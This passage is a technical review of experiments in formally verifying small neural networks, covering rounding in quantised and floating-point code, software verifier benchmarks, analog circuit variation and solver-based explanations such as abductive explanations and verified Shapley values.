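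A faster version frees a random group of neurons at each step. It needed 47 calls for class 0 and 41 for class 1, but kept 42 and 45 requirements. Another version uses adversarial attacks to guess which neurons matter and calls Marabou only to check the result. It needed one call for class 0 and three for class 1. The size of its result is uncertain because the text lists 43 and 39 neurons, while the table lists 61 and 54.

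According to the paper, Coarsen also made the guaranteed regions about 10⁵ times larger in volume. The estimate starts from a training record near the middle of the region, changes one feature at a time until the record no longer meets the requirements, and multiplies the resulting lengths. With 30 features, a 10⁵ increase means each length grew by an average factor of only 1.47. Much of the extra volume may consist of impossible records. The increase in covered test cases is smaller but more informative, because those cases are real patients.

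The network classified 109 of the 114 test cases correctly. If the guarantee holds for all inputs with the required states, every covered case must be among those 109. The two final regions together cover 108 cases, all but one of the correct predictions.

However, checking whether the proof covers a new patient requires running the network to see which neurons are on, which already gives the prediction. The proof adds a guarantee about other inputs with the same neuron states, but it does not establish how far a patient's measurements can change before one of those states changes. A tiny measurement error could change the diagnosis of a patient near the edge of the region, so proving local robustness would still require a separate query with a box around that patient's record.

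## Experiments on fixed-point, floating-point and analog versions of the networks

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers. A program or chip uses a limited number of digits, so it computes a slightly different function. A property that holds for the original network may fail for the version in use.

### How rounding can break a proved property

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* gives an example with two hidden neurons:

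f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

The network's output must never fall below 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), the exact output is 2.745, which satisfies this property. A device that uses fixed-point numbers keeps a set number of binary digits after the point. With six digits, every number is a multiple of 1/64. If the device cuts off the remaining digits, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64 and the output is 2.6875, which violates the property. If the device rounds to the nearest multiple instead, the inputs become 48/64 and 32/64 and the output is 2.75, which satisfies it. A verifier must therefore account for how the device rounds as well as how many digits it keeps.

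All of the error in this example comes from the inputs, because the weights are whole numbers and the later steps are exact. A real-number verifier would have found the problem if the user had asked about a box of radius 1/64 around the input. A wider box does not account for errors in the weights or later steps, so for those the user needs a limit δ on the error in each output score. The margin between two classes is then off by at most 2δ, so a real-number proof also applies to the implemented network if the smallest margin is greater than 2δ. The two-input network in the worked example had a smallest margin of 0.1. Rounding errors in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would be roughly a million times smaller than that, but with a fixed-point step of 1/4 they could easily exceed it.

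Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between them grow with their size. Manino and colleagues show that rounding can make the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), decrease as x grows, though mathematically it never does. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029, because adding 1 takes the denominator just past 16, where the gaps double in size, and the computer rounds it up. Rounding also depends on the order of additions, which common file formats for networks don't specify, so a proof about the exact outputs has to refer to the code that computes them.

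It is unclear how often this changes a verdict in practice. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of competition networks into C and reran the counterexamples that real-number verifiers had found. They reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 properties. They had no similar check for properties that the verifiers had proved.

### Why each neuron costs more to verify

Over the real numbers, a ReLU network with four inputs, seven hidden neurons and three outputs needs ten linear equations and at most seven binary variables. An exact model of the code represents each number as a string of bits and each operation as a logical circuit. The network performs 49 multiplications and 49 additions. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers combines 1,024 pairs of bits, so the multiplications alone involve about 50,000 pairs. The solver can discard many of these because the weights are known. But rounding turns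 each linear function into a step function, so the solver can no longer treat an activation pattern as a single linear problem.

The problem also gets harder in theory. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* cites a proof that verifying quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much harder problems. Like NP-completeness, PSPACE-hardness describes the worst case.

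Manino and colleagues provide good evidence that the difficulty does not come only from the number of inputs. They trained 16 ReLU networks with a single input to imitate a polynomial. Over the real numbers, a one-input network with one hidden layer is trivial to verify. Yet ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, solved only the 6 simplest of 96 problems on these networks within 15 minutes each. The team found the correct answers by running each network on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, about two billion in total, which would be infeasible with four floating-point inputs.

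Researchers who model the arithmetic exactly therefore have a reason to use a small network even if the dataset has few features.

### A quantised Iris network

For its Iris experiment, *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* uses a network with seven hidden neurons and tanh, a smooth activation function. The researchers scaled the inputs to between 0 and 1, trained the network in floating point, and then converted it to fixed point. No neuron's value could exceed 23.3 in magnitude, so they reserved six bits for the sign and integer part to prevent overflow. They varied the total word length from 6 to 32 bits, leaving 0 to 26 bits for the fraction.

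They replaced tanh with a table of its values at steps of 0.01 between −6 and 6. ESBMC then translated the C code into a bit-level formula and passed it to an SMT solver. Although the network was small, every query ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB when they switched off ESBMC's simplification of expressions. Computing an interval for each variable beforehand made some proofs up to 100 times faster but did not help find counterexamples.

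The researchers used a clustering algorithm to choose one centre for each species, then placed nine input boxes around each centre, with sizes from 1% to 50% of each feature's range. This gave 27 properties, each requiring the network to predict the right species throughout one box.

The percentages probably don't refer to the range of the whole dataset. The average petal widths of versicolor and virginica are about 1.3 and 2.0 cm, a difference of 29% of the full range, and the differences on the other features are smaller relative to their ranges. If the centres were near these averages, the two species' boxes would overlap at sizes above about 30%, and no network could satisfy both properties. Yet ESBMC proved both at 40% for most word lengths. The percentages may refer to each species' own range, or the centres may have been further apart.

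Seventeen of the 27 properties held at every word length. The verdicts for the other ten changed at least once.

| Species | Box size | Word lengths with a proof | Word lengths with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 40% | 6, 7, 9–32 | 8 |
| Setosa | 50% | 6, 7, 32 | 8–31 |
| Versicolor | 20% and 30% | 6, 8–32 | 7 |
| Versicolor | 40% | 6, 8, 12–32 | 7, 9–11 |
| Versicolor | 50% | 6 | 7–32 |
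| Virginica | 20% and 30% | 6, 8–32 | 7 |
| Virginica | 40% | 6, 8, 9, 11–32 | 7, 10 |
| Virginica | 50% | 6 | 7–32 |

The perfect result at 6 bits almost certainly does not indicate robustness. With no fractional bits, the only possible inputs between 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, so many boxes may contain no possible input. Any statement about all the inputs in such a box is trivially true.

With six bits reserved for whole numbers, an 8-bit word leaves two for the fraction, so each input can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This gives 5⁴ = 625 possible inputs to the network. At 12 bits there are 65⁴, or about 18 million. An ordinary computer could run a ten-neuron network on all of them and check every property without an SMT solver. The small number of inputs also makes the erratic verdicts at short word lengths less surprising, since enlarging the box slightly can add a new input.

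From 12 bits upwards, the only verdict that changed was the one for the largest setosa box, at 32 bits. The researchers checked the counterexamples for 8, 16 and 32 bits in a MATLAB version of the network that computed tanh without the table. If that version used the original weights, the original network violates the property for the largest setosa box, even though ESBMC proved it for the 32-bit version.

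The table is a weakness of the experiment because its entries are 0.01 apart, while the step between fixed-point numbers is already below 0.008 at 13 bits. The paper recommends that the table's error be much smaller than that step. A proof is exact if the device uses the same table, but it may not apply if the device computes tanh differently. With a finer table in steps of 0.001, across word lengths of 8, 16 and 32 bits, all nine queries that had produced counterexamples ran out of resources, as did two of the 72 that had produced proofs.

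Verification times generally rose with word length up to about 15 bits and then levelled off. The pattern varied a lot between properties, and some showed no trend. The researchers suspect that the size of the box and the number of active neurons affect verification time more than word length does. The paper says its timings contradict the theory that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, but the experiment compares quantised networks only with each other, so it does not test that theory.

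The same method also handled much larger networks. It proved one property on all 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, while Marabou ran out of resources on 13. But the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Marabou was run on a more precise network. The fixed-point format had 28 bits for the whole-number part and only four for the fraction, which rounds every value to a multiple of 1/16.

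### Searching for the fewest bits

Using fewer bits saves memory and power, but compressing a network too far can change its predictions. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) combined a search for short word lengths with a check by ESBMC. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by repeated variation and selection, to choose the number of bits for each layer. It minimizes the total number of bits while preserving the network's predictions on a list of sample inputs. ESBMC then checks whether the original and compressed networks predict the same class throughout a box around each of several samples, one from each class. If it finds an input where they disagree, that input is added to the list and the search starts again.

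Only the weights and biases lose precision. Both networks do their arithmetic in 64-bit floating point, so the check covers the effect of compressing the weights but not the effect of running the network on a low-precision device.

For an Iris network with three hidden neurons, the method assigned 4 bits to the hidden layer and 3 to the output layer. Accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33%, which probably means three fewer correct predictions. Matos and colleagues do not state the size of the test set, but the percentages fit 28 and 25 correct predictions out of 30, a fifth of the dataset. The results for a similar dataset of 210 wheat grains also fit a test set of one fifth, or 42 grains.

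A competing compression method, GPFQ, classified only 7 of 30 flowers correctly (23.33%). That difference is large enough to take seriously, although 30 flowers are too few for a precise estimate. GPFQ compresses one neuron at a time, which Matos and colleagues suggest is a disadvantage in very small networks. On images of digits, GPFQ was at least as accurate as their method.

The paper's abstract describes a guarantee "that the network's output does not change after quantization", but the predictions for at least three flowers changed. These changes are consistent with the proof, which covers only the three boxes. To guarantee the same accuracy, the boxes would have to include the test flowers, or ESBMC would have to check the whole input space.

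Every successful run also finished in one round because ESBMC accepted the first candidate, so the experiments didn't test whether counterexamples help the search. The genetic algorithm was also unnecessary for the Iris network. With at least 2 bits per layer, only six combinations total less than 7 bits, and trying them all would have shown whether any worked.

The number of inputs still matters in this kind of verification. On the digit networks, the equivalence check finished when 5 or 10 pixels could vary but timed out when all 784 could. The paper also describes a second Iris network, with two layers of 20 neurons, but reports no results for it.

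### Software verifiers on floating-point code

Manino and colleagues' NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 problems with known answers, is the most thorough test of how well current tools verify neural network code. None of its networks were trained on UCI data, but many are similar in size to networks that were. The problems fall into nine categories. The percentages below are averages over eight software verifiers, each given 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per problem.

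| Category | Problems | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions, such as exp | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a limit on how fast the output can change | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that imitate logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that imitate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
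| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a string of signs | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Networks that control vehicles and other systems | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that predict how a physical system will move | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The average tool thus solved less than a tenth of the problems in every category of whole networks. Differences between the tools were large.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | False alarms | False proofs |
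|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, but it reported a violation in 426 of its 492 definite answers. A program that always reported a violation would have been right 462 times and wrong 450 times. CBMC did better than that, but on activation and mathematical functions it was wrong more often than right.

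A false proof is more serious than a false alarm, which wastes time, because it could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. PeSCo produced all ten false proofs, on networks that imitate logical formulas and are similar to the networks researchers build for hardness proofs.

Many of the false alarms involved functions such as exp and tanh, whose code the tools did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied an implementation from a standard C library, CBMC and Pinaka returned almost no incorrect verdicts on problems with such functions. But CPAChecker and PeSCo returned verdicts on more of these problems than before, and most of their verdicts were wrong.

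ESBMC performed best among the tools that made no mistakes, but it could prove very little about whole networks. (Everyone on the team is involved in developing ESBMC, though they ran it without changes.) It solved 16 of 108 problems on the networks with a limit on how fast the output can change, which have two to four inputs. Ten of the 16 involved the smallest networks, with two layers of four neurons. On wider networks, it found some counterexamples but proved nothing. An Iris network with eight hidden neurons in floating-point code is therefore close to the limit for this tool, although real-number verifiers can handle far larger networks.

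Both Iris studies above also used ESBMC, which is a reason for some caution about their results. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC returned many false proofs on NeuroCodeBench because of an error in its k-induction algorithm. The developers discovered the error only when they released the first version of the benchmark. The command printed in the 2021 Iris study does not turn on k-induction, so the error probably did not affect its results. Matos and colleagues do not say which settings they used.

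The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved only 114 but gave no wrong answers.

### Analog circuits

An analog chip represents numbers as electric currents, which saves power but makes the weights depend on how the transistors were manufactured. Two chips with the same design can therefore compute different functions. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) verified networks against this variation. Their experiments vary the circuit but keep each flower's or patient's measurements fixed, so their proofs don't cover measurement errors.

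The team used an Iris network with one hidden layer of 8 neurons and a Wisconsin Diagnostic network with 30 inputs and hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons. Each weight has 64 possible settings. Simulations of a single neuron showed that two transistor parameters explain most of the variation. For each setting, the team fitted a polynomial that gives the actual weight as a function of those two parameters, and added an error term for the remaining variation.

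Because the same two parameters affect the whole chip, the weights vary together. To keep track of this, the team used polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

where c is the centre, each g is a fixed vector, and each factor α can take any value from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, such as α₁² or α₁α₂.

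Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two weights that both equal 1 + 0.2α. The result is

(1 + 0.2α)² = 1 + 0.4α + 0.04α²

which lies between 0.64 and 1.44. A polynomial zonotope can store this expression exactly. An ordinary zonotope has no squared term, so it has to replace α², which lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is a new independent factor. The lower limit then drops from 0.64 to 0.60. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. In one Iris example, polynomial zonotopes proved the prediction correct, while ordinary zonotopes produced a set too large to do so.

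For the breast cancer circuit, the method took 9.5 seconds per patient, compared with about an hour and a half for 1,000 simulations. For Iris, it took 1.15 seconds instead of 14 minutes. Fitting the polynomials took another 12 minutes, but the team had to do that only once for all the networks.

For one breast cancer patient, the computed set contained 998 of 1,000 simulated outputs, although it is supposed to contain every possible output. It missed two mainly because the team limited each of the two parameters to within three standard deviations (3σ) of its usual value. The simulations drew the parameters from a normal distribution, which puts about 0.27% of values outside that range. With two parameters, up to 0.54% of simulated circuits, or about five in 1,000, should fall outside the assumptions of the proof.

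The 3σ limit does not fully explain why an average of only 99.08% of simulations for breast cancer and 98.01% for Iris fell inside the set. On Iris, about 20 simulations in 1,000 fell outside it, around four times as many as the limit would explain. The fitted polynomials or the error term must therefore have missed some of the variation.

The guarantee is sound for the mathematical model but not for every chip the factory might produce. It covers circuits whose two main parameters stay within the chosen range and whose weights match the fitted polynomials to within the error term. An output outside the set may still fall on the correct side of the decision threshold and give the right diagnosis, but the proof does not rule out an error.

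A wider range covers more chips but makes predictions harder to verify. The next table gives the share of test cases the network classified correctly and, for each range, the share the team proved correct for every circuit in the model.

| Dataset | Test cases | Correct without variation | Proved within 1σ | Proved within 2σ | Proved within 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
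| Iris | 75 | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |

The coverage of about 99% applies to the 3σ range, where the team could verify only 27 of the 100 breast cancer cases. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues point to the much better results at 2σ and conclude that about 95% of manufactured circuits would be usable. But 95% is the chance that one parameter stays within 2σ. If the two parameters are independent, both stay within 2σ in about 91% of circuits.

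The networks are small because the physical variation grows as signals pass through the layers, not because the verifier is slow. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues report that this variation was already large in the breast cancer network and would prevent bigger networks from making useful predictions.

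## Experiments that query the verifier many times: explanations and output distributions

Coarsen, the procedure that found which neuron states guarantee a cancer diagnosis, needed 102 calls to a verifier for one class. A similar series of calls can find which input features guarantee a prediction.

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values from one record that guarantees the network's prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. Popular methods such as LIME observe how a model behaves on inputs near the record and offer no such guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, believed they were the first to use abductive reasoning to explain machine learning models.

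### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm works like Coarsen, but with features in place of neuron states. It starts with every feature fixed at its value in the record and frees them one at a time. A feature stays free only if a verifier proves that the prediction cannot change. This takes one verifier call per feature, so an Iris record, with four features, needs four calls.

Suppose a network classifies a flower as setosa with a margin of 1. For simplicity, assume the margin is linear and that freeing sepal length can lower it by up to 0.3, sepal width by up to 0.1, petal length by up to 0.4 and petal width by up to 0.8.

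| Feature tested | Features free during the test | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | sepal length | 0.7 | stays free |
| Sepal width | both sepal features | 0.6 | stays free |
| Petal length | both sepal features, petal length | 0.2 | stays free |
| Petal width | all four | −0.6 | fixed again |

The explanation is petal width alone. The network would call any flower with this petal width setosa, whatever its other measurements.

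Testing the features in the opposite order gives a different explanation. Petal width can now stay free, because the margin is still at least 0.2, but petal length and sepal length cannot. The explanation contains these two features. It is minimal because neither is redundant, even though a shorter explanation exists.

Ignatiev and colleagues use the verifier's counterexamples to find the smallest explanation. Each counterexample changes some of the features, and fixing any one of those features rules it out. The method picks the smallest set of features that rules out every counterexample found so far, then uses the verifier to check whether fixing that set guarantees the prediction. If it doesn't, the verifier returns a new counterexample and the method tries again. For the setosa flower, this takes at most five calls, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the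 number of features.

These queries let each free feature vary over its whole range and hold the others fixed, whereas a local robustness query might let every feature change by 5% of its range. The early calls are easy because few features are free. A single hidden layer of 20 neurons has at most 21 regions with one free feature, compared with 6,196 with four, so the difficulty of a call depends on how many features the algorithm has freed.

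Whole ranges also bring in many more impossible inputs, such as petals 1 cm long and 2.5 cm wide, which can make an explanation longer than real flowers require. In the Parkinson's data, an explanation could include both RAP and DDP, although each determines the other. (The results that Ignatiev and colleagues and their successors report for named datasets do not include the Parkinson's data, so it is unclear how often this happens.)

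### Times for one and two hidden layers

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 datasets from UCI and a related collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They compared the SMT solver Yices2 with the MILP solver CPLEX and allowed 30 minutes to explain every record in a dataset. They did not try specialised neural network verifiers, because the algorithm needs a solver that can add and remove constraints between calls.

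Carvalho and colleagues later used CPLEX on networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on datasets with the same 12 names. The times below are average seconds per explanation. For the two-layer networks, they are the times with the original encoding.

| Dataset | Features | Features kept, one layer | SMT, one layer | MILP, one layer | MILP, two layers | Two-layer time per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
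| glass | 9 | 7.8 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.2 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.2 | did not finish | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| australian | 14 | 8.8 | 1.38 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
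| hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| spect | 22 | 7.3 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 2.64 | 0.12 |
| auto | 25 | 20.0 | 2.69 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| backache | 32 | 19.3 | 5.08 | 0.85 | 11.44 | 0.36 |

The last column gives the time per call, assuming one call per feature. With one-hot encoding, the true number of calls may be higher. The "breast-cancer" dataset is probably the one from Ljubljana, so we can infer little about the Wisconsin data from these timings.

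Ignatiev and colleagues write that MILP "consistently outperforms" SMT, but the SMT solver had the lower average time on heart-statlog and voting. MILP's advantage is clearest in the slow cases. The slowest single explanation took 60.74 seconds with SMT and 2.75 seconds with MILP.

With two hidden layers, calls usually took longer on datasets with more features, but a call on auto, which has 25 features, took about as long as one on glass, which has nine. This is probably because few of auto's features can be free at once. In the one-layer experiment, the average explanation for auto kept 20 of the 25 features, so only about five were free by the end. For backache, about 13 were free, and a two-layer call took 11 times as long as on auto. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained different networks.

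With the second hidden layer, explanations took 13 times as long to compute for the backache dataset, but only twice as long for auto. Some of this difference may be due to the computers used.

The explanations were often long, keeping 60.5% of the features on average. On nine of the 12 datasets, at least one record's explanation kept every feature. For such a record, changing any single measurement far enough while holding the others fixed would change the prediction. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor narrow down which measurements to focus on.

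Searching for the smallest explanation shortened explanations only a little. For hepatitis, it reduced the average from 11.4 features to 9.4, but the MILP solver took 2.89 seconds instead of 0.06. For australian, auto and backache, neither solver explained all the records within the time limit.

Ignatiev and colleagues also explained the predictions of networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguish two handwritten digits. An explanation took about 53 seconds on average with MILP. With one call for each of the 784 pixels, that is 0.07 seconds per call, about three times as long as for breast-cancer or backache in the same study. The networks were no larger than those for the tabular datasets, and most of the extra time came from the larger number of calls. The SMT solvers could not explain any image within an hour.

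The voting table records how members of the US Congress voted on 16 bills, and the task is to predict each member's party. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on it and explained the same member's classification with each. The explanations contained three to five votes, while an earlier method for explaining Bayesian networks needed nine. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the shorter explanations could also mean that the neural networks rely on fewer votes, which wouldn't make the explanation method better. The four explanations also differed, so an explanation for one network may not hold for another trained on the same data.

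### A smaller encoding

Carvalho and colleagues wanted to know whether a more compact description of the network would make the solver faster. Ignatiev and colleagues had written each neuron's input as a difference y − s of two non-negative numbers, with a binary variable forcing one of them to be zero. The neuron's output is then y. Carvalho and colleagues replaced this with the usual MILP encoding, which doesn't need s and saves one variable and one constraint per hidden neuron.

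They also had to encode the possibility of a different prediction. A robustness check can minimise the margin separately for each rival class, but they put all the rivals into one query. If o is the score of the predicted class and oⱼ the score of rival j, they add a binary variable q for each rival and the constraint

o − oⱼ ≤ (u − lⱼ)(1 − q)

where u is an upper bound on o and lⱼ is a lower bound on oⱼ. Setting q to 1 forces the rival to score at least as high as the predicted class, and setting it to 0 makes the constraint harmless. At least one q must be 1. If the solver finds no solution, no rival can win or tie.

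On the two-layer networks, the smaller encoding made no clear difference to explanation times. The original encoding had the lower average on seven of the 12 datasets, but the gap was mostly smaller than the variation between records. The smaller encoding was faster to build on 11 datasets, by up to 18%, because building it requires the solver to compute bounds for every neuron.

The paper's other main figure, an overall improvement of 16% on heart-statlog, is for the building time plus the time for a single explanation. Building happens only once per network, so the saving over 200 explanations would be less than 1%. The results were better for networks with one hidden layer on the voting data, where the new encoding reduced explanation times by about 8% to 41%.

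### Trying interval arithmetic before the solver

Most of the work in computing an explanation is calls to the MILP solver, so avoiding some of them is an obvious improvement. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, run interval arithmetic before each call. If this proves that the prediction cannot change, they skip the call and leave the feature free. Otherwise, they give the solver the new bounds, which are often tighter than those for the whole input space because some features are fixed. The new bounds can also make some binary variables unnecessary.

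Their example has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the class scores are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.5. At the input (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4. With x₁ fixed at 0.7 and x₂ free, interval arithmetic bounds the first score between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so the predicted class stays the same and x₂ can be left free.

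With x₁ free instead, the ranges are 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9, which is inconclusive. The solver would find that the scores tie whenever x₁ is at most 0.2, so x₁ has to stay fixed. (The paper gives the upper limits as 1.0 and 0.5. That must be a slip, because the winning score at the original input is already 1.4.)

The next table compares the total times for a selection of their networks. Both methods produce the same explanations.

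| Dataset | Features | Network | Records explained | Original (seconds) | With interval arithmetic (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3 layers of 3 | 15 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Iris | 4 | 6 layers of 6 | 15 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Wine | 13 | 6 layers of 8 | 18 | 4.77 | 5.72 |
| Sonar | 60 | 6 layers of 8 | 21 | 16.53 | 31.75 |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 layers of 12 | 21 | 160.78 | 58.52 |
| Digits | 64 | 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505.43 | 375.80 |
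| MNIST | 784 | 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,170.63 | 2,513.24 |

Interval arithmetic slowed the algorithm on every Iris and Wine network, but reduced the time by 89% on the largest Digits network. Testing only on Iris would have made the idea look useless, because the original method already explained an Iris prediction in less than a tenth of a second, so there was little time to save.

The paper's account of where the savings come from is less convincing. It reports that total solver time for MNIST fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Yet every feature that stays fixed needs at least one solver call, because interval arithmetic can only show that a feature is not needed. The reported solver time is also close to 3 milliseconds per record on Iris, Wine, Sonar and Digits, regardless of the network, so it may cover only one call per record. The totals in the table do not depend on this measurement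 and are better evidence for the method.

### Cutting the range of a feature in half

In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) still call a solver but give it smaller problems. They split the range of a continuous feature at its midpoint and check the halves separately, as a verifier does when it splits an input box. The tighter bounds in each half may remove some binary variables, and a counterexample in either half ends the check. They split at most three features, which creates up to eight parts.

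The experiments used networks with 16 neurons per layer on five of the datasets from the earlier studies. Cutting made the method slower in every case with two hidden layers, but the results varied with four.

| Dataset | No cuts (seconds) | Three features cut (seconds) | Change | Binary variables removed with three cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart-statlog | 3,317.58 | 1,974.47 | −40% | 4.75% |
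| australian | 6,156.11 | 3,867.26 | −37% | 23.38% |
| glass | 217.89 | 171.31 | −21% | 2.00% |
| auto | 387.34 | 460.04 | +19% | 0% |
| hepatitis | 463.45 | 625.97 | +35% | 1.50% |

Queiroz and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the removal of binary variables. This explanation fits the results on australian but not those on heart-statlog, where the improvement was larger even though cutting removed few variables beyond the 3% that were unnecessary from the start. On the three-layer auto network, one cut feature reduced the time by 13%, two increased it by 22% and three reduced it by 9%, without removing any variables. They chose the features at random, so some of these differences may be due to chance. More runs with different features would help to show whether they are.

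Depth had a much larger effect than cutting. On heart-statlog without cuts, going from two hidden layers to four added only 32 neurons but raised the total time from 9.65 seconds to 3,317.58, a factor of 344. The largest networks in this study had 64 hidden neurons, while leading verifiers can check robustness on networks with a million. Those verifiers check small boxes and use methods designed for neural networks. Using a general-purpose MILP solver with several features free across their whole ranges makes the problem much harder.

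### From single values to ranges

An abductive explanation with exact values rarely applies to another person. If it fixes a cancer patient's mean cell area at 1,001, it does not cover a patient with an area of 1,002. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) replaces each value with a range.

They illustrate the aim with an iris that a classifier labels versicolor. A heuristic method called Anchors might explain the label with the rule that a sepal width of at most 3.0 cm and a petal length above 1.5 cm mean versicolor. The rule covers many flowers, but it cannot hold for an accurate classifier, because many virginica flowers also meet both conditions.

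An earlier method widened each range in small steps and called the solver after each one. Small steps require many calls, while larger ones can overshoot the point where the prediction changes and leave the range too narrow. Onestep, a method by Rocha Filho and colleagues, instead uses the solver to find the nearest value at which the prediction can change, and ends the range just short of it. This takes one optimisation for each end of each range.

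The order of the features still matters. In the setosa example, suppose the explanation fixes petal length and sepal length, and the smallest margin with the other two features free is 0.1. If the method raises the upper limit on petal length first, it can use up the entire 0.1 and leave no room to raise the limit on sepal length.

The second method, Twostep, first widens each range by only a fraction of the available margin. With the fraction set to one half, petal length gets 0.05, and sepal length gets half of what remains, 0.025. A second pass then gives the last 0.025 to petal length. Both ranges now extend upwards, so the explanation is likely to cover more real flowers.

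Across 12 datasets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60% more records than Onestep's but took 55.65% longer to compute. The extra time seems worthwhile, since an explanation that covers only one record is of little use for understanding the network. Both methods guarantee the prediction throughout their ranges, but a different order or fraction could produce different ranges.

### Shapley values

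An abductive explanation either includes a feature or leaves it out, while a Shapley value is a number that measures the feature's average contribution to the network's output, over every way of choosing which other features are already known. For a set S of known features, let v(S) be the average output when those features have the patient's values and the rest come from a sample of other records. The contribution of feature i to S is v(S with i added) − v(S).

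For example, suppose f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input to explain is (1, 1), and the only comparison record is (0, 0). The output is 1 when both features are known and 0 otherwise. Adding x₁ therefore increases the output by 0 if x₂ is unknown and by 1 if x₂ is known. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two increases, 0.5.

With 30 features, the standard exact method evaluates all 2³⁰ (about a billion) sets of known features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses branch and bound instead. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, starts with all the sets in one group and uses bound propagation to compute lower and upper bounds on the output for any set in the group. It then splits groups into the sets that include a chosen feature and the sets that don't.

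In the example, the contribution of x₁ first has bounds of 0 and 1. Splitting on x₂ gives one group where it is exactly 0 and one where it is exactly 1. More generally, when the algorithm bounds one feature's value, a group that includes r of the other features and excludes t of them has a total weight of

1 / ((r + t + 1) × C(r + t, r))

The weighted sum of all the groups' bounds gives guaranteed limits on the Shapley value. The algorithm can stop splitting a group once the group's lower and upper bounds are equal, so it may not need to check most of the sets individually.

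Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on UCI datasets with 100 comparison records and a 600-second time limit. The times below are medians over ten test records. A bound is "within 10%" if the midpoint of the limits differs from the true value by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
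| BreastCancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

The number of features suggests that "BreastCancer" is the Wisconsin Diagnostic dataset. Again, the number of features alone does not predict the time. VeriSHAP took only 13 seconds to find loose bounds for Sonar, which has 60 features, but could not reach the same tightness for three datasets with fewer features, including Hepatitis.

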